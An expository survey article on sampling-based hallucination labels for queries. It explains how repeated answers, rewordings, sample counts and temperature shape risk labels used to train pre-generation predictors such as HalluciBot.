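# Sampling-based hallucination labels and the prediction of query-level risk in language models

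## What does it mean to label a query, and not an answer, for hallucination?

A large language model is a program that generates text. It sometimes hallucinates, meaning it produces fluent, plausible answers that are false. Most research on hallucination examines answers after the model has written them. A smaller body of work starts from the query, which is the question or instruction a user gives the model, along with any accompanying passage or answer options. Researchers give a model the same query several times, check each answer, and label the query with how often the model fails. They then use the labelled queries to train risk predictors, which estimate the chance of a wrong answer before the model responds.

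Labeling a query for hallucination makes sense only because a model can answer the same query correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that, under identical instructions, sometimes gave the target of the drug Sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D, which is not. An answer-level label marks each of those replies right or wrong, while a query-level label describes the mix of right and wrong replies.

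### From one query to many answers

Language models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words that might continue "So long and thanks for". The word "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. A query therefore determines a probability distribution over possible answers, most of which are never generated.

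The program can pick the next token in different ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", and the resulting text is the greedy answer. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so "the" comes up about a third of the time. An answer drawn this way is a sample. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10, all four words have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

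Greedy decoding in theory returns the same string every time, and in practice it comes close. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that repeated greedy runs on the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases.

Samples can also vary without ever being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Variation among answers is therefore different from their error rate, and the labels discussed here mostly concern the error rate.

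### What counts as a hallucination

"Hallucination" has a wider meaning than these studies give it. Farquhar and colleagues note that in older work on summarisation and translation, it meant content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". It has since come to include false statements about the world. Many researchers still distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which add claims the input cannot support. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives an example of each: a summary that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome when the source has it in Paris, and a summary of an article about Paris that says the city has Europe's largest rainforest. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to cover all these uses by defining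 a hallucination as an inaccurate picture, visible to the user, of some reference world, which the evaluator has to specify.

Research on query-level risk usually takes an answer key as its reference world, so "hallucination" in practice means an answer that is wrong according to that key. *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?* (Watson, Cho and Srishankar, 2024), which introduced the risk predictor HalluciBot, compares each output with the dataset's reference answer by approximate string matching and counts every mismatch as a hallucination. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or is close enough to it in wording and meaning, and counts everything else as an error.

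This definition of hallucination is narrower than the usual one. If a model names the right city but adds invented history, a check that looks only for the city will pass the answer. A biography or an open-ended essay has no single reference answer, so it cannot be labeled this way. Miftakhova and Zaytsev acknowledge that their framework needs correctness to be a yes-or-no property and does not apply directly where correctness is graded or subjective.

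The same rule also counts errors that other researchers would not call hallucinations. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model with training data ending in September 2023 that is asked, after the Paris games, about the latest Summer Olympics. The answer "Tokyo" is out of date, so it is wrong according to an up-to-date answer key. But it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues class it as a factual error rather than a hallucination.

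"I don't know" is harder to classify. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors because, unlike admissions of uncertainty, they give the reader no warning. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish confident errors from admissions of uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work. A string-matching rule counts "I don't know" as a failure because it matches no accepted answer. That is defensible for deciding whether a model can handle a query, since the user still has no answer. But it is a poor basis for claims about how often a model misleads people, so the hallucination rates in this literature are best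 read as error rates.

### The hallucination rate of a query

With "wrong" settled, the hallucination rate of a query x has a short definition:

p(x) = Σₐ P(a | x) · 1[a is wrong]

The sum runs over every possible answer a. P(a | x) is the probability of that answer given the query, and the last term is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. So p(x) is the probability that a single sampled answer is wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev treat p(x) as the quantity a risk predictor should estimate. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) use the expected success rate, which is 1 − p(x).

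In an invented example, a weak model receives the query "What is the capital of Australia?" and has only four possible answers, each a single token. The probabilities at temperature 1 are made up, and those at lower temperatures are calculated from them.

| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Sydney | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
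| Melbourne | 0.20 | 0.12 | under 0.01 |
| Perth | 0.05 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| **Hallucination rate** | **0.60** | **0.51** | **0.21** |

The greedy answer is Canberra, so labeling the query by its greedy answer marks it as safe, even though 60% of samples at temperature 1 are wrong. Six samples give only a rough estimate of that rate. They might be Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney, Canberra and Sydney, which is four wrong out of six, or an estimate of 0.67. Four is the most likely number of wrong answers, but it occurs only 31% of the time. Three wrong answers occur 28% of the time, five 19%, and six about 5%.

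The gap between the greedy label and the true rate can be far larger than in this example, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev point out that it can approach 1 in either direction. The most probable answer may be correct while nearly all the remaining probability is spread over many different wrong answers, so the greedy label is "correct" although almost every sample is wrong. Or the most probable wording may be wrong while most of the probability lies on variants of the right answer.

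The hallucination rate is one of several sensible summaries of the distribution. Lugoloobi and colleagues distinguish it from whether the greedy answer is correct, whether a majority vote over several samples is correct, and whether any sample is correct. In the Canberra example at temperature 1, the hallucination rate is 0.60, but a vote over very many samples would select the correct city, and five samples would include it at least once 92% of the time. The same query can therefore look easy if the test allows enough attempts.

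A measured hallucination rate depends on which answers count as correct. In an example from *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024), Llama-2-7B was given a few news snippets with topic labels and asked to label one more, about two British canoeists. The correct label was "Sports", and six of 24 sampled answers were counted as wrong, a rate of 25%. Three of those six were "Olympics" and one was "Athletics". Accepting these four as correct would have left two errors, a rate of about 8%, with no change in the model.

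"Sydney" would be labeled a wrong answer to the question whichever model wrote it, but the query's hallucination rate depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature. The table shows the effect of temperature. Lowering the temperature doesn't always reduce the rate. For example, if Sydney had a probability of 0.40 and Canberra 0.35, the rate would rise to 1 as the temperature approached zero.

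There is direct evidence that the model and the prompt affect a query's label. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, sampled five answers to each of 3,000 mathematics problems in ten languages from eight model configurations. They define success separately for every combination of problem, language and model configuration, since a model may solve a problem in English and fail on its translation. Rewording a question within one language also matters. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* compares repeated samples of one wording with answers to equivalent wordings, all at temperature 0.7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from the model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was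 different. Different wordings produced more disagreement in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found the same instability across 13 models. For some models, paraphrasing switched the answers to more than 23% of questions between right and wrong, though overall accuracy usually changed only modestly.

Gumaan defines a hallucination risk for a whole model as the probability of a hallucination on a random input. A model with a risk of 20% might hallucinate every time on a fifth of its queries and never on the rest, or one time in five on every query. In the first case, a good predictor could identify which queries users should avoid. In the second, it could not separate the queries because they would all have the same risk. Distinguishing these cases requires a hallucination rate for each query.

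### Why anyone wants the rate in advance

Repeated sampling measures a query's hallucination rate, but it is hard to use in a working system. The model must answer every query many times, and checking those answers requires a reference answer, which real users' questions do not come with. A risk predictor needs the repeated samples and reference answers only for training. After that, it can estimate the rate with one small calculation before the language model writes anything.

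The system can then act on the estimate. It can decline to answer, or retrieve documents and answer from those. If the wording is the problem, it can ask the user what they meant or rewrite the query, a use that Watson and colleagues emphasise. It can also send the query to another model. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) chooses the model with the highest value of V·s − c, where s is the predicted probability of a correct answer, c is the expected cost and V is what a correct answer is worth. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 cents, a small model costs 1 cent and a large one costs 4 cents. On an easy query, where their success probabilities are 0.95 and 0.98, the small model is chosen because its value is 8.5 cents and the large model's is 5.8. On a hard query, where the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.90, the values are 3 and 5 cents, so the large model is chosen.

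Reported savings vary widely. Lugoloobi and colleagues matched their best single model on a mathematics benchmark at up to 70% lower cost. Paganelli and colleagues routed queries across ten languages and, compared with always using the model with the highest average success, cut modelled cost by 13.0% and raised the success rate by 0.7%.

### How researchers score predictors and labels

A handful of measures recur in this literature. Some of them need a yes-or-no label, so take "risky" as the positive class.

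Precision is the share of flagged queries that are risky, and recall is the share of risky queries that the predictor flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). A useless predictor can still have a high F1. For example, if 60% of queries are risky, flagging every query gives a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75.

AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random risky query above a random safe one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a predictor can have a high AUROC even if all its probabilities are too high or too low, as Paganelli and colleagues note.

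A predictor is well calibrated if, among queries to which it assigns a risk of 0.3, about 30% of sampled answers are wrong. A predictor that assigns the overall error rate to every query may be perfectly calibrated, but it is not useful for telling hard queries from easy ones. Routing requires both calibration and the ability to distinguish hard queries from easy ones, because the formula above directly compares the probabilities predicted for different models.

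Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, such as a person and an automatic check, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It equals (observed − chance)/(1 − chance). The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If two labellers each mark 10% of answers as wrong and agree on 90% of all answers, chance would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.44.

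## How are repeated samples turned into a label?

A query's label depends on how its answers are collected and on the rule that combines the results. The obvious way to collect answers is to ask the same question repeatedly. Two pipelines from J.P. Morgan AI Research instead have a language model reword the query first, so most or all of the answers behind a label are responses to reworded versions of the query.

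### HalluciBot's pipeline

HalluciBot's labels come from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Watson and colleagues prompt it to rewrite each query in five "radically different ways". They request all five rewordings in one call, which discourages duplicates, and set the temperature to 1 for variety.

GPT-3.5 then answers the original query and the five rewordings once each, again at temperature 1. These are six calls to the same model with the same settings, though the paper describes them as six independent "agents". Only the question changes between calls, so an extractive query keeps its passage and a multiple-choice query keeps its options in the same order. At each step, the model samples only from the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

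String matching then checks each answer, ignoring case and allowing small spelling differences and extra words. For multiple-choice queries, the letter of the right option also counts as correct. Some closed-book datasets need a different rule because their reference answers are whole sentences. For example, a WikiQA answer, from a dataset built from Wikipedia, passes if its similarity in meaning to the reference sentence is above 60%.

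Write a₀ for the answer to the original wording and a₁ to a₅ for the answers to the rewordings. Watson and colleagues then compute:

- observed rate = (1/6) · Σᵢ 1[aᵢ is wrong]
- any-error label = 1 if the observed rate is above 0, and 0 otherwise
- consensus label = 1 if the six answers include more than one distinct answer, and 0 otherwise

The main version of HalluciBot predicts the any-error label, which labels a query "hallucinatory" if even one answer is wrong. A second version also predicts the consensus label, and a third predicts the number of wrong answers, from 0 to 6.

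Despite its name, the consensus label is 1 when the answers disagree, and it does not depend on the reference answer. Watson and colleagues added it because agreement on a wrong answer suggests a misconception, while disagreement may mean that the model is uncertain or the query is badly written. The formula works best when answers come from a fixed list. In free text, "Canberra" and "Canberra, Australia" count as different answers unless the program merges them first.

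### The 2026 pipeline

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, study whether features such as vagueness or nested clauses make a query riskier. Their revised pipeline uses GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to both reword and answer queries. It still runs at temperature 1 and collects six answers, but the six versions GPT-4o answers do not include the original wording.

The new pipeline also filters the rewordings. For each one, a program computes a similarity to the original:

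similarity = 0.6 · E + 0.4 · C

E compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. C is the average of two scores from a cross-encoder, a small network that reads both texts together, with one score for each order of the texts. The pipeline keeps the first six rewordings whose combined score reaches 0.85. Since neither E nor C can exceed 1, a rewording needs at least 0.75 on E and 0.625 on C to pass.

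Each answer then receives a score:

h = 0.6 · J + 0.3 · F + 0.1 · B

J is an LLM judge's yes-or-no verdict. F is a fuzzy string similarity between 0 and 1. B is BLEU-1, roughly the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference answer, with a penalty for short answers. An answer counts as hallucinated if h is above 0.5. The query's triage label is safe if no answers are hallucinated, borderline if one to three are, and risky if four to six are.

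As printed, this rule has a problem whichever way J is coded. F and B rise as an answer gets closer to the reference, and the judge is asked whether the answer is correct. If J = 1 means "correct", a perfect answer scores 1.0 and is labeled hallucinated. If J = 1 means "wrong", the rule gives sensible labels, but F and B still raise the scores of good answers, which moves them toward the hallucinated label.

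Under either reading, the LLM judge alone decides the triage label, although the formula combines three checks. The score is at least 0.6 when J is 1 and at most 0.4 when J is 0, whatever the values of the two text measures, F and B. With a threshold of 0.5, F and B therefore cannot change the label. They affect only uses of the score itself, such as tuning the weights against human labels.

The published results suggest that the description is wrong and the labels are not reversed. Watson and colleagues report that 69.0% of extractive queries are safe, compared with 33.4% of closed-book queries. If the labels were reversed, "safe" would mean that all six answers were wrong, and GPT-4o would have failed every time on most queries that came with a passage containing the answer.

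These shares are also surprisingly familiar. Sorting HalluciBot's published counts of wrong answers into the same three classes gives almost identical results:

| Query type | HalluciBot, GPT-3.5 (safe / borderline / risky) | 2026 pipeline, GPT-4o (safe / borderline / risky) |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 69.0% / 23.0% / 8.0% | 69.0% / 23.0% / 8.0% |
| Multiple-choice | 47.4% / 29.8% / 22.8% | 47.0% / 29.9% / 23.1% |
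| Closed-book | 33.4% / 22.0% / 44.7% | 33.4% / 22.0% / 44.5% |

Both papers use the same collection of queries, but they describe different models, rewording prompts and correctness checks. Those differences should have changed the shares by more than a fraction of a percentage point. Perhaps the 2026 analysis reused some or all of the earlier labels. Until someone explains the match, it would be unwise to treat the 2026 labels as an independent replication or as firm evidence about GPT-4o.

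### One query under every rule

Suppose a model answers six versions of "What is the capital of Australia?" with Canberra, Canberra, Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Canberra. Two of the six answers are wrong. The table shows the label each rule gives this result and which other results would get the same label.

| Rule | Label with 2 of 6 wrong | Numbers of wrong answers that give the same label |
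|---|---|---|
| Observed rate (soft label) | 0.33 | 2 only |
| Any-error label | Yes | 1 to 6 |
| Triage label | Borderline | 1 to 3 |
| Consensus label | Disagreement | 1 to 5, and 6 if the wrong answers differ |
| Correctness of the most common answer | Correct | 0 to 2, and 3 or 4 if the wrong answers differ enough |

So the same six answers can get a query labeled hallucinatory, borderline or correct, depending on the rule. The any-error label puts a query with one wrong answer in the same class as a query that the model always gets wrong. The triage label separates those two cases, but it also separates three wrong answers from four while treating one and three alike. Under both rules, a query is safe only if all six answers are right, so a single error can change its label.

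The consensus label measures only whether the answers agree, so six answers of "Sydney" would have received the same label as six answers of "Canberra". It is useful alongside a correctness label but cannot replace one.

Only the observed error rate preserves the number of errors. Miftakhova and Zaytsev use this rate as a training target without first reducing it to a class.

### Why reword the query?

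Both J.P. Morgan papers give memorisation as the reason for rewording the queries. The queries come from public benchmarks, so a model may have seen them, with their answers, during training. Asking the original question six times could then show only that the model remembers that sentence. Watson and colleagues want to detect "truthful hallucination", their term for a model's inability to answer differently worded versions of a question. Dropping the original wording altogether, as the 2026 pipeline does, takes the same reasoning further.

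To measure the effect of rewording, Watson and colleagues repeated the simulation on nearly all the same queries, drawing six answers to each query's original wording.

| Result | Original wording six times | Original plus five rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| All six answers correct | 56.4% | 44.3% |
| At least one answer correct | 78.3% | 79.4% |
| Most common answer correct | 68.7% | 67.4% |
| Average accuracy of the answers | 67.9% | 63.9% |
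| Fleiss's kappa | 0.815 | 0.690 |

Fleiss's kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labellers, which here are the six answers.

Rewording raises the share of queries with at least one wrong answer from 43.6% to 55.7%, a net change from "no" to "yes" in the any-error label for about one query in eight. The most common answer is much more stable, losing only 1.3 points. Watson and colleagues conclude that rewording adds useful variety while preserving the model's central tendency.

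That conclusion is only partly right, because average accuracy also falls by four points. The rewordings were harder than the originals, as well as more varied. In the run with rewordings, GPT-3.5 answered the original wordings correctly 68.6% of the time. Its average over all six versions was 63.9%, so its accuracy on the five rewordings must have been about 63.0%. The gap is similar for every type of query: 92.1% on the originals against 86.2% on the rewordings for extractive queries, 76.3% against 70.9% for multiple-choice, and 55.9% against 50.3% for closed-book.

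Memorisation would produce such a gap, but so would rewordings that change the question. The extractive results are some evidence that memorisation is not the only cause. An extractive query comes with a passage that contains the answer, so the model has less need to remember it. Yet the share of extractive queries with six correct answers fell from 83.6% to 69.0%, the largest drop of the three types. Some of that drop could also occur if the rewordings share fewer words with the passage than the original questions do.

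*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* gives better evidence that wording itself matters, because its paraphrases had passed a check for meaning. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, and two other OpenAI models checked whether each one still had the same meaning as the original question. Human annotators agreed with the results on 97 to 98% of 1,072 pairs. The study then compared five answers to one wording with one answer to each of five wordings. Using five wordings raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark, and lowered the chance that all five were correct by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Both effects were statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations.

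In that study, "at least one correct" rose by about as much as "all correct" fell. In HalluciBot's comparison, the gain was 1.1 points and the loss was 12.1. This imbalance is consistent with the lower average accuracy of HalluciBot's rewordings, and it means the 12.1-point drop does not measure sensitivity to wording alone.

### Does the label describe the query or its neighbourhood?

Six answers to one exact query give an estimate of its hallucination rate, p(x). With rewordings, the observed rate estimates something else. Call the original x₀ and the rewordings x₁ to x₅. The expected value of HalluciBot's observed rate is

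(1/6) · [p(x₀) + p(x₁) + … + p(x₅)]

This is the average risk of a small neighbourhood of queries. In the 2026 pipeline, x₀ drops out, and the average covers six rewordings.

When each sample uses a different wording of the query, one awkward rewording can largely determine the label. Suppose the model fails 10% of the time on the original wording and on four rewordings, but 70% of the time on a fifth. With one sample of each version, the expected observed failure rate is 20%, twice the rate for the original. The probability of at least one error, which determines the any-error label, is 82%, compared with 47% for six samples of the original.

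For some purposes, the neighbourhood is the better target, because people phrase the same request in many ways and a company choosing a model may care more about the request than about one phrasing of it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* argues for this view and defines a question's "accessibility" as the probability that a model succeeds across wordings with the same meaning. For the median model in that study, the result on the benchmark's own wording was the opposite of the result on most wordings for 15.3% of questions in TruthfulQA and 11.3% in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

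A neighbourhood label is less suitable for choosing between wordings, which is one of HalluciBot's main proposed uses. Rewriting a query helps only if some wordings are riskier than others, but the label combines the results for all of them and attaches the total to the original. The training data therefore contains no direct comparison between two wordings of one question. Yet in Watson and colleagues' examples, HalluciBot puts the risk of at least one hallucination at 12.3% for "Is military conscription mandatory in the United States?" and 73.7% for "Do US citizens have to serve in the military?" It may have learned something general about wording from differences between queries, but these labels are not enough to confirm that the second version is six times as risky.

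### When a rewording changes the question

Averaging over a neighbourhood makes sense only if every version has the same correct answer. Requesting "radically different" rewordings at temperature 1 can produce versions with different answers. In one of HalluciBot's published examples, "What are found in moist forests that break down decaying plant material?" is reworded as "In what type of forests can we find organisms that decompose rotting plant material?" This changes the correct answer from an organism to a kind of forest. A correct answer to the rewording won't match the original reference answer, and under the any-error rule, that mismatch is enough to label the original query hallucinatory.

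A rewording can also make a question easier. The TruthfulQA question "What did the word 'posh' originally stand for?" suggests the popular but false story that the word is an acronym. Asking for the term's "original meaning" instead removes most of that suggestion. GPT-3.5 may then answer correctly, but its answer is little evidence of how risky the misleading original is.

HalluciBot's pipeline had no filter for such changes. Watson and colleagues did use a model to score how well-formed the questions were, and the rewordings averaged 0.87, against 0.77 for the originals. But that model assesses grammar and completeness, and the question about types of forest is grammatical. The team recognised the problem in one case, leaving out the unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, partly because they could not tell whether rewording had made a question answerable from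 the passage.

The similarity filter in the 2026 pipeline is a clear improvement, but its score may not heavily penalise questions that share a topic and vocabulary while asking for different things, like those in the forest example. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* targets this problem more precisely by asking a judge whether two questions have the same meaning.

### Known and unknown facts

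Researchers have also used repeated answers to sort questions by what a model knows. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question, using the fraction of correct samples as the target. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used a similar measurement to sort questions into four categories. They needed to identify facts the model did not already know so they could test whether training on those facts makes it hallucinate more.

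They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model without instruction training. They placed four solved examples before each question to show the model the expected format, and repeated this with ten random sets of examples. For each set, they collected one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. They counted only exact matches as correct.

| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
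|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% | 1.8% |

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a natural mix of all four kinds of question. The last column shows its accuracy afterward on separate questions sorted into the same four categories. Accuracy fell steeply from one category to the next, so the categories captured a real difference in what the model could answer.

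This scheme is more lenient than the any-error label. It counts a fact as at least weakly known if just one of 170 answers is correct, whereas the any-error label marks a query as hallucinatory if just one of six answers is wrong. The Canberra query, with four right answers and two wrong, would count as known under this scheme and hallucinatory under the any-error label.

Under a lenient rule, lucky guesses can count as knowledge. Asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, the model gave greedy answers that included "film director" and "actor", while its samples included "musician" and the correct "journalist". A model guessing common occupations could produce the same pattern. A model that gives the right answer only 2% of the time has about a 96% chance of giving it at least once in 160 samples. Gekhman and colleagues argue that a model which sometimes produces the right answer must have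 some association with the fact. The 14.1% accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions, compared with 1.8% on Unknown ones, gives this some support, although accuracy after fine-tuning would also be higher on questions that are easy to guess.

Gekhman and colleagues varied the examples before the question but not the question itself. This reveals some of the model's sensitivity to its prompt without risking a change in the question's meaning. When they used fewer than ten sets of examples, the Unknown category included more questions that the model could answer after fine-tuning. But a model that had memorised a question would still receive it in the familiar wording each time, so this method does not address the concern that led Watson and colleagues to reword their queries.

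## How many samples does a label need?

A sampled label is an estimate with a margin of error, like an opinion poll result. Studies use quite different numbers of samples. Watson and colleagues use six answers per query, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev use ten. Lugoloobi and colleagues draw 50 from small models but only five from the larger GPT-OSS-20B, because of the cost.

### The margin of error

Suppose a query has hallucination rate p and the model answers it N times independently. Each answer is wrong with probability p, like the toss of a weighted coin. The observed fraction of wrong answers then has:

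- mean: p
- standard error: √(p(1 − p)/N)

The standard error is the typical distance between the observed fraction and the true rate. Halving it takes four times as many samples.

| Samples (N) | Standard error if p = 0.1 | Standard error if p = 0.5 | Upper bound on p after zero errors | Chance of at least one error if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 45% | 41% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 39% | 47% |
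| 10 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 26% | 65% |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 10% | 96% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 6% | over 99% |

The fourth column gives a 95% one-sided bound, the value of p at which (1 − p)^N equals 0.05. A model that fails 39% of the time would still get all six answers right one time in 20. So the "safe" label in Watson and colleagues' triage scheme, which requires zero errors in six answers, does not rule out a fairly high failure rate on a given query.

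Most safe queries have error rates well below the bound, though. If we set aside one of each query's six answers at random, then by HalluciBot's published counts, that answer is wrong only about 4% of the time when the other five are all correct. The 39% bound matters for a guarantee about a single query, but much less for averages over a dataset.

### The any-error label depends on N

With more samples, the observed error rate settles on p. The any-error label drifts toward "yes" instead, because its probability of being "yes" is

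1 − (1 − p)^N

As the number of samples grows, the chance of a "yes" label approaches 1 for any query with a hallucination rate above zero. A query that the model gets wrong 10% of the time has a 47% chance of a "yes" with six samples and a 96% chance with 30, even though the query and the model are the same. The safe class in the triage scheme also shrinks as samples are added.

The share of queries in a dataset labeled "hallucinatory" depends partly on how many answers are sampled per query. In HalluciBot's counts, about 55% of queries have at least one wrong answer among six. The share would have been about 48% with three of those six answers chosen at random, and 36% with one.

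HalluciBot's predictions should be interpreted with the same care. If all six versions of a question were equally risky, its score of 73.7% for "Do US citizens have to serve in the military?" would correspond to a hallucination rate of about 20% per answer, and its score of 12.3% for the wording about conscription would correspond to about 2%.

### Why the greedy label is biased

Many earlier studies based the label on a single greedy answer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev argue that this is a biased stand-in for the hallucination rate p. The label is 1 if the greedy answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its bias is either 1 − p or −p.

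In one of their extreme cases, the correct answer might have probability 5% and 95 different wrong answers 1% each, so the greedy label is 0 but the true hallucination rate is 0.95. In the other, a wrong answer might have probability 5% and 95 phrasings of the right answer 1% each, so the label is 1 but the true rate is 0.05. The bias also varies from query to query and doesn't necessarily follow the true risk, so a probe trained on greedy labels may learn quirks of the decoding method.

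A single random sample also gives a label of 0 or 1, but this label is unbiased because its average over many repetitions is p. One random answer is therefore a noisier label than the greedy answer, but a better one to average over thousands of queries.

Actual gaps tend to be smaller than the extreme cases. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared single greedy runs with repeated sampling at temperature 1. On 27 web-search questions from the GAIA benchmark, the greedy run got 63% right, while the average success rate under repeated sampling was 54%. On 15 simulated household tasks, the greedy run failed four, but the model completed two of those in at least ten of 15 sampled attempts each. Both test sets are small, and web search results can change between runs, so some of the GAIA gap may not come from decoding.

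### Why the observed error rate is the best unbiased estimate

Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove that the observed error rate is the unique minimum-variance unbiased estimator of p, which means it has the smallest spread of all the formulas that are right on average for every possible p. They use two standard theorems, but the argument is short enough to follow directly. Let T be the number of wrong answers among N.

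1. **The estimate is unbiased.** Each answer contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the expected value of T/N is p.
2. **Only the count matters.** A particular sequence of right and wrong answers has probability p^T(1 − p)^(N − T). This is the same for every ordering with T errors, so the order contains no information about p.
3. **Using the order can't help.** Take any unbiased formula that depends on the order, and replace its value with the average over all orderings that have the same T. The new formula is still unbiased, and averaging cannot increase its variance.
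4. **Only one formula based on the count is unbiased.** If there were two, their difference d(T) would average zero for every p. Write that average as a sum over T and divide it by (1 − p)^N. The result is a polynomial in p/(1 − p) that equals zero everywhere, so all its coefficients are zero and the two formulas are identical.

Since T/N is unbiased and depends only on the count, it must be that formula.

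The proof compares T/N only with other unbiased estimates, and a biased estimate, such as the greedy label, can sometimes be closer to the truth. If the greedy answer is correct, the label's squared error is p², while the average squared error of the observed rate is p(1 − p)/N. The greedy label's error is smaller whenever p is below 1/(N + 1), which is about 9% for ten samples. Many queries may be in that range or the corresponding range near 100%. In HalluciBot's data, nearly two-thirds of queries had either no wrong answers or six. That may be one reason soft labels improve some probes only slightly.

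The proof also assumes that the samples are independent, that they are all drawn at the same temperature, and that the correctness check is right. If the check makes systematic mistakes, extra samples only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

### Rewordings are not independent samples

HalluciBot's labels don't fully meet the first assumption. GPT-3.5 writes all five rewordings in one call, so each one depends on those before it, and they are not independent draws from all the ways to ask the question. The six answers come from separate calls, so they are independent once the wordings are fixed.

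How much this matters depends on what the label is supposed to estimate. Suppose the model always answers three of the six versions correctly and always fails on the other three. Retesting it on the same six versions will give an observed rate of 0.5 every time, although the formula above gives a standard error of 0.20. But a new set of rewordings could produce a very different rate.

For the wider neighbourhood of possible wordings, the formula can be wrong in either direction. If one misreading carries over into several rewordings, their results will be positively correlated. With an average correlation of r between versions, the effective number of answers is N/(1 + (N − 1)r), so at r = 0.2 six answers are worth only three independent ones. But the instruction to make the rewordings "radically different" could spread them out, so that they cover the neighbourhood better than independent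 draws would. We cannot tell from HalluciBot's counts alone which effect is stronger.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the query, the wording and the repetition as separate sources of variance. Averaging over wordings reduces the variance from wording only if the wordings are exchangeable, which requires them all to measure the same thing. The rewording whose answer is a kind of forest instead of an organism does not meet this requirement.

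Ignoring correlation can make error bars far too narrow. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studies repeated verdicts from language-model judges and compares the estimated error rates with human labels. Intervals that assumed independence contained the judges' actual false acceptance rate in none of 42 settings. On one dataset, they were about 12 times narrower than intervals that allowed for correlation. These are repeated judgements of an answer rather than repeated answers to a query, so the size of the error may not carry over. But a shared cause of failure would produce the same kind of overconfidence in both cases.

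### Temperature changes what the label measures

Temperature also affects the label, and taking more samples does not average out its effect. At temperature 1, the Canberra query has a rate of 0.60 and a 54% chance of a "risky" triage label from six samples. At temperature 0.1, its rate is 0.21 and that chance is 2%. Both labels can be right because they describe different ways of running the model.

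Miftakhova and Zaytsev sample at temperature 1, which avoids having to tune an extra setting. They did not test how well a probe trained on those labels works when the model runs at another temperature. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends reporting how results change with choices such as temperature, alongside the main estimate.

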